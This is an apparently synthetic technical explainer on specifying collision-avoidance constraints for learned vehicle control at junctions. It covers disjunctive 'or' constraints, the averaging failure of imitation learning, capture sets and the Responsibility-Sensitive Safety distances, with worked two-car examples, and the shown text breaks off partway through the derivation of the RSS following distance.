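# Specifying collision-avoidance constraints for learned vehicle control, including constraints joined by "or"

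## Background: vehicles at a junction, state constraints and learned controllers

A collision-avoidance constraint is a condition on the positions and speeds of vehicles that must hold at every moment to keep them from touching. Engineers write such constraints for driver-assistance systems, automated cars and junctions without traffic lights. The controller that has to meet them may be a neural network trained on data or in simulation, with no hand-written rule for when to brake. Two vehicles on crossing paths are safe as long as at least one of them is outside the stretch of road that both paths use. This requirement is awkward to specify because it contains an "or", while constraints are usually written mathematically as a list of conditions that must all hold.

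### Motion along a fixed path

Cars at a junction mostly keep to their lanes, so researchers often take each car's path as given and control only its motion along that path, not its steering. This is called longitudinal control. *Safety Verification and Control for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections* (Ahn and Del Vecchio, 2016) describes each vehicle by its position along its path and its speed. The only input is throttle or brake, between a lower and an upper limit. The state consists of the positions and speeds of all the vehicles at one moment.

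In the simplest model the command is the acceleration itself. Speed changes at the rate u, position changes at the rate v, and under a constant command a vehicle that starts at p₀ with speed v₀ has reached

p(t) = p₀ + v₀t + ½ut²

after t seconds, with u negative for braking. Malikopoulos, Cassandras and Zhang (2016), in *A Decentralized Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*, use this model with bounds on both acceleration and speed. A simulator advances it in short steps. At each step it adds speed times step length to the position, and acceleration times step length to the speed.

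Real cars also have drag, gears and a delay between pedal and wheel. Ahn and Del Vecchio allow a more general equation of motion, provided more throttle never leaves a vehicle further back than less throttle would. Most cars meet that condition, and the simple formula is enough for the arithmetic below.

### Two cars and eight metres of shared road

Cars A and B approach a junction on crossing paths. The conflict zone is the stretch of each path where a car could touch a vehicle on the other path. It allows for the cars' lengths, so a single point can represent each car. The zone runs from 0 to 8 m on both paths, and positions before it are negative. A is at −30 m and B is at −32 m, both travelling at 10 m/s. Each car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s².

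If neither car changes speed, A enters the zone at 3.0 s and leaves at 3.8 s, while B enters at 3.2 s and leaves at 4.0 s. Both are inside for 0.6 s, which counts as a collision in this model.

Either vehicle can avoid the collision by slowing down. If B slows down to enter the zone just as A leaves, it has 3.8 s to cover 32 m. Its braking rate b must then satisfy 38 − ½b(3.8)² = 32, which gives b = 0.83 m/s² and an entry speed of 6.8 m/s. If A slows down instead, to enter just as B leaves, it has 4.0 s to cover 30 m, so 40 − 8b = 30, which gives b = 1.25 m/s² and an entry speed of 5 m/s. Both rates are far below the limit of 5 m/s², but neither leaves any margin, so a real controller would brake slightly harder.

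| Commands | A in the zone | B in the zone | Both inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither car acts | 3.00–3.80 s | 3.20–4.00 s | 0.60 s |
| B brakes at 0.83 m/s² until it enters | 3.00–3.80 s | 3.80–4.97 s | never |
| A brakes at 1.25 m/s² until it enters | 4.00–5.60 s | 3.20–4.00 s | never |
| Each car brakes at half its own rate above, throughout | 3.35–4.41 s | 3.45–4.40 s | 0.95 s |
| Both accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.42–2.94 s | 2.55–3.06 s | 0.39 s |

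The fourth row matters most for what follows because it shows that one car has to go first. Applying half of each remedy is worse than doing nothing, since both cars arrive later but still at the same time, and they take longer to cross the junction.

(Speeding up can also work, but only for A. It clears the zone before B arrives if it accelerates at 1.17 m/s². B would need 2.22 m/s² to clear the zone before A arrives, which is over the limit.)

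### State constraints, "and" and "or"

A state constraint is a condition that the state must meet at every moment. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write constraints in the field's standard form, g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state, u is the command and g is a list of functions whose values must all be zero or less. This form is convenient for most requirements on a car, because each new requirement adds one entry to the list. For example, the speed must not exceed the limit *and* the braking must not exceed 5 m/s² *and* the acceleration must not exceed 2 m/s².

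Ahn and Del Vecchio define the bad set for a junction as every state with two vehicles inside the same conflict zone. For two vehicles A and B, a state is therefore acceptable if A is outside the zone *or* B is outside it. The "or" is inclusive, since the state is also safe when both are outside. A condition that is met when at least one of several alternatives is met is called a disjunctive constraint, and the alternatives are its disjuncts.

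The disjunct that holds can change during a run. When B gives way, both cars are outside at first. From 3.0 s to 3.8 s the constraint holds only because B has not yet entered, and from 3.8 s it holds only because A has left. If both cars cross, a controller that had to commit to either "A is outside" or "B is outside" for the whole run could not satisfy its choice.

Such constraints also have sources other than crossing paths. *Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning* (Mirzaei and Givargis, 2017) is about controlling vehicles on a grid of streets. In one of its formulations, two vehicles are clear of each other if they are far enough apart along one axis of the grid or the other.

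### Three ways to train a policy

A policy, or controller, is the rule that maps the observed state to a command. In learned control it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. The network that Mirzaei and Givargis trained takes the positions and speeds of all vehicles as input and outputs an acceleration for each. Other policies control a single car and treat the rest as traffic. If the policy controlled only B here and A held its speed, B could avoid a collision only by braking.

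In **imitation learning**, an expert controls the vehicle many times while the training program records the state and the command at each step. The program then fits the network to output a command close to the recorded one for each recorded state. The expert can be a person or, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, an optimisation program that makes good decisions but is too slow for use on the road. In the second case, the network is a fast approximation of the optimisation program.

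The "or" already causes trouble at this stage. Suppose B gave way in half of the recordings of the running example, and A gave way in the other half. A network that fits the average command then learns the behavior in the fourth row of the table, although no expert drove that way. A policy can avoid this averaging by outputting a probability distribution with several peaks. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes such a driving policy, whose distribution has six components.

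**Reinforcement learning** trains a policy without an expert to copy. The policy controls simulated vehicles, a reward function scores each step, and the training algorithm changes the weights so that commands followed by a high total reward become more likely. Most of these methods are model-free, meaning the algorithm never uses the equations of motion and learns only from trials. This makes them easy to apply, but they need a lot of data. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) states that such algorithms need millions of interactions with the environment. In their overview of method families, Schoellig and colleagues state that model-free reinforcement learning has no intrinsic guarantees.

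**Gradients through a model of the motion.** If the equations of motion are known, a program can calculate how a change in the command changes the outcome, without estimating it from trials. In the running example, B's position after 3.8 s is 6 − 7.22b metres, where b is its braking rate, so every extra 0.1 m/s² of braking holds B back by 0.72 m at that time. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) uses this idea to train a network. The program joins the network to a motion model, taken from physics or from measurements, and runs the pair forward over many time steps, adding up a loss. It then applies the chain rule backwards through all the steps to find how each weight affected that loss.

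The three approaches can be combined. *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (2024) uses gradients through simulated motion to reproduce expert trajectories, minimizing the distance between the simulated car and the expert's car. According to the paper, these gradients can vanish or explode over a long run.

### Why speed and comfort leave the cars on course to collide

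A policy trained by reinforcement learning or through a model is only as good as the quantity it optimises. For a car, two natural terms in that quantity are speed and comfort. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) penalises the squared deviation from a desired speed. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), on reinforcement learning for vehicles at a junction, penalises acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

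An objective with only these terms and a desired speed of 10 m/s is zero, its lowest possible value, if neither car brakes or accelerates, because both already travel at 10 m/s. Any braking increases it. If discomfort is measured as half the squared acceleration, summed over time, B's remedy adds 1.3 units to the objective and A's adds 3.1, while the collision adds nothing. Malikopoulos and colleagues measure energy use in the same way and also find that, without the safety constraints, the best command is zero acceleration throughout.

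More training does not help, because the other car's position does not appear in the objective. The gradient therefore contains no information about the conflict, and a policy that drives both cars into the zone together is already optimal. Raising the desired speed does not help either, since the cars still meet when both accelerate as hard as they can (last row of the table). Something in the training has to depend on whether both cars are in the zone at once.

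### Discouraging a collision and ruling it out

The obvious fix is to penalize collisions during training. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) places this at the lowest of three levels of safety. At the first level, training encourages the policy to meet the constraint, typically through a penalty. At the second, the constraint holds with at least a stated probability. At the third, every constraint holds at every time step.

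An optimiser will risk a penalty if the expected return is high enough. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) gives each vehicle +50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for every time step of one second. Suppose a vehicle can go now, with collision probability p, or wait one second and cross safely. Leaving discounting aside, the expected reward is 50 − 350p for going now and 45 for waiting. A policy that optimises this reward perfectly would therefore go now whenever p is below 1 in 70, or about 1.4%, to save one second. This suggests that the reward does not give safety the strict priority that the paper describes.

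Mirzaei and Givargis tried large negative rewards for collisions and found that the agent became too cautious about moving, which could make learning infeasibly slow. Collisions still happened, and they eventually gave the simulated vehicles an emergency stop that the policy could not override.

An experiment by Xie and Liu shows that a collision penalty can leave some risk of crashing even in a simple setting. One controlled car crosses a junction among four others that hold their speed, and the reward combines the speed term with a penalty that grows as the distance to another car shrinks. They trained policies by four reinforcement-learning methods and ran each method's policies 20,000 times, with 1, 20, 26 and 79 crashes. All of these crashes were avoidable, because a slow search with full knowledge of the model found a collision-free crossing from every starting state. The average reward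 was a poor guide to safety. The method with 26 crashes came closer to the best achievable reward than the one with 20, because a few crashes barely change an average over thousands of runs. One crash in 20,000 is a good result for a penalty, but the method that achieved it used the exact motion model and by far the most data. Even that result comes from simulation and does not guarantee that the next run will be free of collisions.

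The two kinds of constraint can look alike when written formally. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares a formulation that limits the expected number of visits to unsafe states with one that requires safety with probability 1 at every time step. If the limit is 0.001, a policy that puts both cars in the zone for one time step in every thousand runs satisfies the first formulation but violates the second.

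According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the main advantage of penalties is that they need no explicit model of the vehicle or its surroundings, because the policy learns about safety from experience. That experience includes unsafe states, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on a road. A guarantee against collisions does need a model, and it holds only if the model's assumptions do. For example, a proof that assumes a car can brake at 5 m/s² doesn't apply if the car manages only 3 m/s² on a wet surface.

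*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) counts collisions in autonomous driving among the cases where a single violation is bad enough to justify hard constraints, even though these require accurate models and make the controller more cautious. It recommends combining penalties during learning with a separate component that enforces the constraint once the vehicle is driving.

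## Writing "never both in the junction" as a choice between inequalities

A training program can penalise or forbid a collision only if it can compute from the cars' positions whether they are colliding. For two cars and one conflict zone, this takes four inequalities joined by "or".

### From the bad set to four inequalities

Let p_A and p_B be the positions of cars A and B along their paths. The zone in the running example runs from 0 to 8 m on both paths, so a state belongs to the bad set when

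0 < p_A < 8 and 0 < p_B < 8.

All other states are safe. To get conditions for them, negate the line above using De Morgan's rule: the negation of "X and Y" is "not X or not Y". Car A is inside when p_A > 0 and p_A < 8, so it is outside when p_A ≤ 0 or p_A ≥ 8. The same holds for B. The negation of "A is inside and B is inside" is therefore

p_A ≤ 0 or p_A ≥ 8 or p_B ≤ 0 or p_B ≥ 8.

The constraint holds if A is before the zone, A is past it, B is before it, or B is past it. If neither car brakes, A is at 5 m and B is at 3 m after 3.5 s, so all four conditions fail.

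The standard form g ≤ 0 needs a single number for this requirement. Manda, Chen and Fazlyab (2024), in *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation*, build such numbers from conditions of the form s ≥ 0. They take the minimum for "and", the maximum for "or", and a change of sign for "not". For the two cars this gives

c = max(−p_A, p_A − 8, −p_B, p_B − 8),

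and the state is safe when c ≥ 0, so g is simply −c. After 3.5 s without braking, c is −3, because B would have to be 3 m further back to be out of the zone. After 2 s, with A at −10 m and B at −12 m, c is 12.

If p_A is drawn on the horizontal axis and p_B on the vertical axis, the bad set is a square with sides of 8 m, and a crossing is a curve that starts at (−30, −32) and moves only up and to the right. *Energy- and Time-Efficient Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning Using Augmented DAG Search* (Akbari, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2026) plans junction traffic in these coordinates, where a collision-free plan is a path around rectangular obstacles. Without braking, the curve is a diagonal line through the square. If B gives way, the curve passes below the square and touches its corner at (8, 0). If A gives way, the curve passes above the square and touches its corner at (0, 8).

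Both remedies touch a corner of the zone because they use the least braking that works. The strict inequalities above treat the edge of the zone as safe, so one car may enter at the instant the other leaves. Akbari and colleagues include the edge in the forbidden region, but their planner only rejects moves through the interior, so it also allows moves that touch the edge. An optimiser will usually end up exactly on this edge, so any safety margin has to be included in the zone's length.

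### The same condition for vehicles in a plane

The formula above needs a fixed path for each vehicle. Mirzaei and Givargis use a version that works with positions on a map. Mirzaei and Givargis represent each vehicle as a disc with a safe radius R. Two discs are clear of each other when the distance between their centres is at least 2R, which in coordinates is

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (2R)².

This is a single inequality with no visible "or", but it is no easier to satisfy. The forbidden region is a disc, and a vehicle can still go round it on either side. Mirzaei and Givargis report that a general-purpose solver failed with this constraint even for two vehicles on a 2×2 grid. They therefore replaced it with a condition on the horizontal and vertical gaps:

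|x₁ − x₂| ≥ 2R or |y₁ − y₂| ≥ 2R.

An absolute value is at least 2R when the quantity inside is either at least 2R or at most −2R. Writing this out gives four linear inequalities:

x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2R or x₁ − x₂ ≤ −2R or y₁ − y₂ ≥ 2R or y₁ − y₂ ≤ −2R.

Vehicle 1 is to the right of vehicle 2, or to the left, or above, or below. The forbidden region is now a square that contains the original disc, so any pair of positions that passes the new test also passes the old one. However, the square also excludes some safe positions near its corners. With R = 2.5 m, the new test rejects two vehicles separated by 4 m in both directions, even though they are 5.7 m apart and clear of each other.

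(The paper calls this a constraint on the 1-norm, which is the *sum* of the two gaps. The inequalities it gives actually limit the larger gap. A constraint on the sum would be unsafe, since gaps of 3 m and 3 m add up to 6 m, although the centres are only 4.2 m apart.)

Mirzaei and Givargis used the four inequalities in a conventional optimisation program, as a baseline for their trained network. The network's reward did not include the inequalities, and training relied on the emergency stop instead.

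### Why the average of two safe plans is unsafe

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays in the set. Each of the four inequalities describes one side of a straight line, which is a convex set. Joining convex sets with "and" always gives another convex set, but joining them with "or" usually doesn't. For example, the corners (8, 0) and (0, 8) of the square are both safe, but the point halfway between them, (4, 4), is unsafe because it puts both cars in the middle of the zone.

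The same thing happens with commands. If we average the two remedies in the running example, A brakes at 0.625 m/s² and B at 0.416 m/s². B then enters the zone at about 3.45 s, almost a second before A leaves.

Imitation learning produces this average when the experts are evenly split and training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the recorded command. For car A, half the recorded accelerations are −1.25 m/s² and half are 0 m/s², so the mean, −0.625 m/s², gives the lowest training error of any single output, even though it leads to a collision.

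An uneven split does not fix this. If B yields in nine recordings out of ten, the mean has A braking at 0.125 m/s² and B at 0.75 m/s², and both cars are in the zone together for about 0.18 s. Every mixture of these two remedies fails, because each remedy leaves no margin and adding any amount of the other puts both cars in the zone at once. Even if the experts are more cautious and each brakes twice as hard, the fifty-fifty mean has A braking at 1.25 m/s² and B at 0.83 m/s². A then enters at 4.0 s and B at 3.8 s, and they are inside together for about a second.

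A real network observes the cars again at every step, so it could in principle recover from a bad first command. In this case, the first command makes recovery harder. Without braking, A would reach the zone 0.2 s before B, but the averaged commands shrink that lead to 0.1 s. The later states are therefore closer to a tie, where the recordings are most likely to conflict.

Averaging is harmless if the network's input determines who yields. If the experts always let the car with the earlier arrival time go first, each state has only one kind of command. But the commands then change abruptly when the order of arrival changes, and a network whose output varies smoothly has to produce intermediate commands near that point. A policy that first picks which car goes first and then picks a braking rate can avoid this.

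Gradient-based training has a related problem. Starting from a policy in which B yields, small changes towards "A yields" lead through commands that cause collisions. A safe route exists, but it passes through commands that stop both cars. B stops before the zone if it brakes at 1.57 m/s² or more, and A if it brakes at 1.67 m/s² or more, so a policy could brake both cars at least this hard and then release B. Neither car crosses while both are stopped, so an objective that rewards progress would discourage this route.

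### More vehicles and more zones

A larger junction has many places where paths cross. Ahn and Del Vecchio (2015), in *Semi-autonomous Intersection Collision Avoidance through Job-shop Scheduling*, give each of them its own conflict zone, which they call a conflict area. Zone i covers the stretch from α to β on a vehicle's path, with different values of α and β for each vehicle and zone. A state is bad if *some* zone contains *some* pair of vehicles. Negating "some" gives "every", so the safety condition is that for every zone i and every pair of vehicles j and k that cross it,

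p_j ≤ α_ij or p_j ≥ β_ij or p_k ≤ α_ik or p_k ≥ β_ik.

Each of these lines is a clause joined to the others by "and". Akbari and colleagues arrive at the same condition geometrically. They define one rectangular forbidden region for each pair and zone, take the union of these regions, and require the traffic to stay outside it.

Dividing a junction into many small zones is less restrictive than treating it as one zone, because vehicles whose paths never touch don't have to wait for each other. It also makes the formula longer. Ahn and Del Vecchio show a junction layout with 48 conflict areas, drawn to cover the most dangerous intersections in Massachusetts. If exactly two vehicles cross each area, the safety condition has 48 clauses and 192 inequalities. *Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations for Efficient Multi-vehicle Coordination at Intelligent Intersections*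 (2025) also uses a model in which each crossing point belongs to one pair of vehicles.

A formula built this way, as an "and" of "ors", is in conjunctive normal form. An "or" of "ands" is in disjunctive normal form. Picking one inequality from each clause in every possible way converts the first form to the second. For example, "(a or b) and (c or d)" becomes "(a and c) or (a and d) or (b and c) or (b and d)".

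A program can check a state quickly in conjunctive form by looking for one inequality that holds in each clause. The disjunctive form is better for planning, since each of its cases contains only "ands" and is therefore convex, so ordinary optimisation methods work within a single case. However, the number of cases multiplies by four with each clause.

Some of these cases are redundant. Take three cars that share one zone. There are three pairs, hence three clauses and 4³ = 64 cases. But the requirement amounts to "at least two of the three cars are outside", which Manda and colleagues happen to use as an example of a logical constraint. They write it as

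max(min(s₁, s₂), min(s₂, s₃), min(s₁, s₃)) ≥ 0,

where s₁ ≥ 0 would here mean that car 1 is outside. There are three ways to choose the two cars, and each of the two can be before or past the zone, which leaves 12 cases. The table gives the same counts for larger groups in one zone.

| Cars sharing one zone | Clauses | Inequalities in the clauses | Cases by direct multiplication | Cases after removing redundant ones |
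|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 40 | about 1 million | 80 |
| 10 | 45 | 180 | about 10²⁷ | 5,120 |

With several zones, many combinations are impossible because a car that has not reached its first zone can't be past its second. Even so, the 48 clauses of the large junction give about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations before any pruning, far too many to list. Practical methods therefore keep the clauses and search for a suitable combination, usually by choosing which vehicle goes first.

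### Choosing at every moment or once per crossing

A different inequality can satisfy the four-way "or" at each moment, as happens when B gives way.

Mirzaei and Givargis's optimisation program can choose a different inequality at each time step. They use a second "or" to keep vehicles on the street grid, requiring each vehicle to be within the width of a north–south street or within the width of an east–west street. A car that turns a corner satisfies one condition before the crossing, both on it, and only the other afterwards. If the program had to pick one condition for the whole trip, the car could never turn.

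What a controller *can* choose once is the order. If A goes first, the requirement at every moment is

p_B ≤ 0 or p_A ≥ 8,

meaning that B stays before the zone until A is past it. If B goes first, it is p_A ≤ 0 or p_B ≥ 8. Each order still contains an "or", but it switches only once, when the leading car leaves the zone.

If the cars never reverse, every crossing that satisfies the four-way condition also satisfies the condition for one of the two orders. If A enters first, B can't be past the zone yet, so it has to stay before the zone as long as A is inside, which is the condition for "A goes first". In the drawing with the square, a curve that moves only up and to the right passes the square on one side or the other. The argument fails if cars can reverse, because A could then enter the zone, back out and let B through.

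The order can also be written in terms of times. A's exit time must be no later than B's entry time, or B's exit time must be no later than A's entry time. This gives one choice between two inequalities for the whole crossing, whereas a controller that checks positions every 0.1 s for 5 s has 50 choices, each among four inequalities. Ahn and Del Vecchio write the condition as an implication: if vehicle j enters a zone no later than vehicle k, then j must leave before k enters. They apply it to both orders of each pair. In the running example, if neither car brakes, A enters first and would have to leave before B enters at 3.2 s, but it leaves at 3.8 s.

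Working with times also avoids a sampling problem. Suppose B brakes a little too gently and enters the zone at 3.75 s, while A leaves at 3.80 s. If the simulator checks positions every 0.1 s, B is still before the zone at the 3.7 s check, and A is at the far edge at the 3.8 s check. Both checks pass, although the two cars were in the zone together for 0.05 s. To be safe, a simulator that checks positions at intervals needs either a longer zone or a test of the motion between checks.

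### Longitudinal or lateral distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known "or" in automated driving comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's model of when and how a car must react to another. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define a safe longitudinal distance along the lane and a safe lateral distance across it. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe. By De Morgan's rule, it is not dangerous if the longitudinal or the lateral distance is safe.

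This rule has the same structure as the planar formula, with speed-dependent distances in place of the fixed gap 2R. The longitudinal distance, for example, allows for a driver's response time and braking. Two cars side by side on a motorway are too close longitudinally, so they need a safe lateral distance, while two cars in the same lane need a safe longitudinal one. If the rule required both distances to be safe, no car could overtake another.

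When the "or" fails, the response RSS requires depends on which distance became unsafe *last*. If it was the longitudinal distance, the cars must respond longitudinally, which for a following car means braking. If it was the lateral distance, they must stop moving towards each other sideways. The same positions and speeds can therefore require different responses, so a network that sees only their current values may not have enough information to follow the rule. When both distances become unsafe at the same instant, the original definition applies both responses. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) restates the rule so that a tie leads to the longitudinal response only.

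*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) gives an example in which a car and a pedestrian are already too close laterally when the situation begins, and the longitudinal distance becomes unsafe only as they approach each other. Because the longitudinal distance becomes unsafe last, the proper response is longitudinal.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur on a multi-lane road if every car responds in this way. RSS also requires a car to evade another that does not respond, as long as the manoeuvre doesn't violate the evading car's own obligations. It can brake or move aside, because restoring either distance ends the danger. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) checks part of the model with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The proof covers the longitudinal direction, for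 cars driving the same way or towards each other. It is strong evidence for one side of the "or" but does not verify the combined rule.

At a junction the two directions lose their meaning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a car on a main road and another approaching from a side road. Seen from the main road, the second car is moving sideways at full speed, so the lateral distance counts as unsafe long before the two paths meet. The car on the main road would have to slow down for every car approaching a stop sign. They therefore define the longitudinal distance differently where routes cross. It is safe in any of these cases:

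- One route has priority, and the car on the other route can still stop before entering it.
- One car is ahead of the other, and the car behind can stay behind even if the leader brakes hard.
- The periods in which the two cars could reach any shared point do not overlap.

So one half of the original "or" becomes an "or" itself. The last case is close to the condition on entry and exit times above, but allows for a range of possible behaviour by each driver.

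### Right of way as an implication

A right-of-way rule has the form "if A has priority, then B waits until A is past". An implication "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it means the same as "not P or Q". For the two cars, the rule becomes

A does not have priority or p_B ≤ 0 or p_A ≥ 8.

The new disjunct depends on signs and signals, which the controller can read but not change. When A has priority, the rule reduces to the condition for "A goes first". Priority rules are therefore useful in training, because they remove the tie between the two orders, which causes problems when commands are averaged.

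When neither car has priority, however, the rule is satisfied even when both cars are in the zone. A right-of-way rule therefore has to be added to the collision constraint with "and". Joining them with "or", as in "A has a green light, or A is outside, or B is outside", would be a serious mistake because it would allow A to drive into a car that is stuck in the junction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this case under the principle that "right of way is given, not taken", and require the car with the green light to brake if it has enough distance.

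The implication can also be too strict, because it makes B wait even when A, which has priority, is still 200 m away. Under RSS, a car without priority may enter if the car on the main road can stop in time. The RSS paper describes this as crucial in dense traffic. A formula for training would need a similar exception. For example, the rule could apply only when A is within a certain distance of the zone.

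### Position errors, hidden vehicles, pedestrians and queues

The four inequalities assume exact positions. *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles* (2016) assumes only that each position lies in a known interval. A car is certainly before the zone if the upper end of its interval is at most 0, and certainly past it if the lower end is at least 8 m. If the measured positions in the running example can be wrong by up to 1 m, then in the worst case both cars are actually at −31 m and A leaves the zone at 3.9 s. To stay out until then, B has to brake at 1.05 m/s² instead of 0.83 m/s².

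Making the zone longer has the same effect. Ahn and Del Vecchio (2016) use both inflated and shrunk conflict areas. If at most one vehicle at a time occupies each inflated area, the same is true of the real area inside it. Keeping vehicles from meeting in a shrunk area guarantees less, because they could still meet near the edges of the real one.

*Robust Supervisors* also includes cars that the system can't control. It drops the clauses for pairs of uncontrolled cars because it assumes these cars don't crash into each other. With three controlled and two uncontrolled cars in one zone, nine of the ten pairs remain. In a clause with one controlled car, the system controls only two of the four inequalities. The other two may hold by chance, but a guarantee can't depend on them without an assumption about the other driver.

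A hidden vehicle is a more basic problem, because the formula has no clause for a car that the sensors miss. It can hold for every known pair while an unseen car is about to enter the zone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat caution where visibility is limited as a separate rule of RSS. A designer could place an imaginary car at the edge of the visible road and write a clause for it. If B can see 20 m up A's road and assumes that traffic there moves at 10 m/s, a hidden car could arrive in 2 s, so B would have to clear the zone by then or be able to stop before it.

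Pedestrians have no lane, so no fixed stretch of path can serve as a zone. For a person standing on a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider every straight line from the person's position. With a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person needs 50 cm to start moving and stop again, and a car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. For someone running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of roughly 15 m. The same calculation with the same parameters gives about 5 m, so the larger figure either depends on a further assumption or is an error.

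Under RSS, the car is also not responsible for some collisions with pedestrians. For example, a car with a green light may assume that a person waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement. If the person steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not at fault. This may be a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it differs from "never both in the zone" because a policy trained to satisfy RSS could hit someone without violating its constraint.

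Clauses for crossing paths do not prevent rear-end collisions. Ahn and Del Vecchio (2015) assume one vehicle per road, which rules out such collisions. Suppose a third car, C, follows A at the same speed, with a gap of 2.5 m between bumpers. If A brakes at 1.25 m/s² to let B go first and C does not react, C hits A after 2 s. At that moment A is still 12.5 m before the junction, and every clause of the crossing formula holds. To prevent this, the formula also needs to require that A's position be at least a car's length ahead of C's. If C cannot overtake, this requirement is a single inequality, joined to the rest by "and".

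## Which states remain safe once braking limits are counted

The clauses for crossing paths depend only on the cars' current positions. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so two cars can satisfy every clause even when no command can prevent a collision.

### Both cars outside the zone, and a collision already certain

Suppose neither car in the running example brakes or accelerates for 2.4 s. A is then at −6 m and B at −8 m, both still at 10 m/s. Both are outside the zone, and c, the largest of the four position margins, is 8, which is above zero. But even under full braking, A would stop 4 m inside the zone and B 2 m inside it. Both will enter, so one has to leave before the other arrives.

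Ahn and Del Vecchio assume that more throttle never leaves a vehicle further back, which means that only the extreme commands need checking. The car that goes first accelerates as hard as it can, and the other brakes as hard as it can. If that doesn't separate them, nothing will. For a car with speed v at distance d from a point on its path, with maximum acceleration a and maximum braking b,

earliest arrival = (√(v² + 2ad) − v) / a

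latest arrival = (v − √(v² − 2bd)) / b.

If v² ≤ 2bd, the car can stop before the point, so it can delay its arrival indefinitely. A must travel 14 m to leave the zone, and B is 8 m from entering it.

| State | Order | First car's earliest exit | Second car's latest entry | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at −6 m, B at −8 m | A first | 1.25 s | 1.11 s | −0.14 s |
| A at −6 m, B at −8 m | B first | 1.40 s | 0.74 s | −0.67 s |
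| A at −6 m, B at −9 m | A first | 1.25 s | 1.37 s | +0.12 s |
| A at −6 m, B at −9 m | B first | 1.48 s | 0.74 s | −0.75 s |

With B at −8 m, neither car can safely go first, so a collision is certain. With B one metre further back, the cars can cross safely if A goes first, even though B still can't stop before the zone.

That crossing works only if the two cars respond differently. If both brake as hard as they can, which is the obvious emergency response, A stops 4 m inside the zone and B stops 1 m inside it, so they collide. A must also exceed 10 m/s to make the crossing. Under a speed limit of 10 m/s, A leaves the zone at 1.40 s, and a collision is also unavoidable from the state with B at −9 m.

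If the cars in the running example keep going, they can still avoid each other until 2.32 s, but they are not in the zone together until 3.2 s. For the 0.88 s in between, every clause holds even though the collision is unavoidable. A training program that records a cost only when both cars are in the zone records none for these states, and the mistake that caused the collision happened even earlier.

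### Capture sets and controlled invariant sets

The capture set is all states from which no permitted command, now or later, can avoid the bad set. It includes the bad set and states like the one with A at −6 m and B at −8 m.

Every state outside the capture set has at least one sequence of commands that avoids the bad set forever. As the cars follow that sequence, the remaining commands still avoid the bad set, so each new state is also outside the capture set. The states outside the capture set therefore form a controlled invariant set, meaning that some permitted command can always keep the system inside it. It is the largest such set that contains no collisions.

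A designer can also use a smaller one. For example, B can stop before the zone whenever

p_B + v_B²/10 ≤ 0.

These states form a controlled invariant set because full braking leaves the left-hand side unchanged. The condition is easy to check, but it excludes the safe state with B at −9 m. Barrier functions, which limit the command so that the state can't leave such a set, usually start from a simple condition like this.

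The supervisor that Ahn and Del Vecchio design for human drivers uses the largest set. At every time step, usually 100 ms, it predicts where the drivers' current commands would take the vehicles by the next step. If the vehicles could still avoid a collision from there, it lets the commands through. Otherwise it overrides them. In the running example, it would do nothing at 2.2 s because the cars can still avoid each other at 2.3 s. At 2.3 s it would intervene, because another 0.1 s of coasting leads to the state with A at −6 m and B at −8 m. A would then accelerate and B would brake, so A would exit 0.04 s before B entered.

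Ahn and Del Vecchio require the supervisor never to override a driver without need and always to have a safe command available when it does. Controlled invariance gives the second property. The first makes the supervisor unobtrusive, but it also means that every intervention comes at the last moment and uses full throttle or full braking. (With many vehicles, the check turns into a scheduling problem over the possible orders of passage.)

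The analysis so far assumes that the system controls both cars. If it controls only B, its commands must keep B safe whatever A does, including braking. If A stops 4 m inside the zone, B cannot wait for it to leave, so −9 m is not a safe starting position. B would have to start at least 10 m back to have room to stop. The capture set is therefore larger when the system controls only one car, and how much larger depends on what the designer assumes about the other car's driver.

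### Deriving the RSS following distance

RSS makes such assumptions explicit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the safe distance behind another car by a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes until it stops.

Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time, a the highest acceleration during it, b_own the braking that the rear car guarantees, and b_front the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The distance has four parts:

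- At constant speed, the rear car would cover v_r·ρ during the response time.
- Accelerating adds ½aρ² and raises its speed to v_r + aρ.
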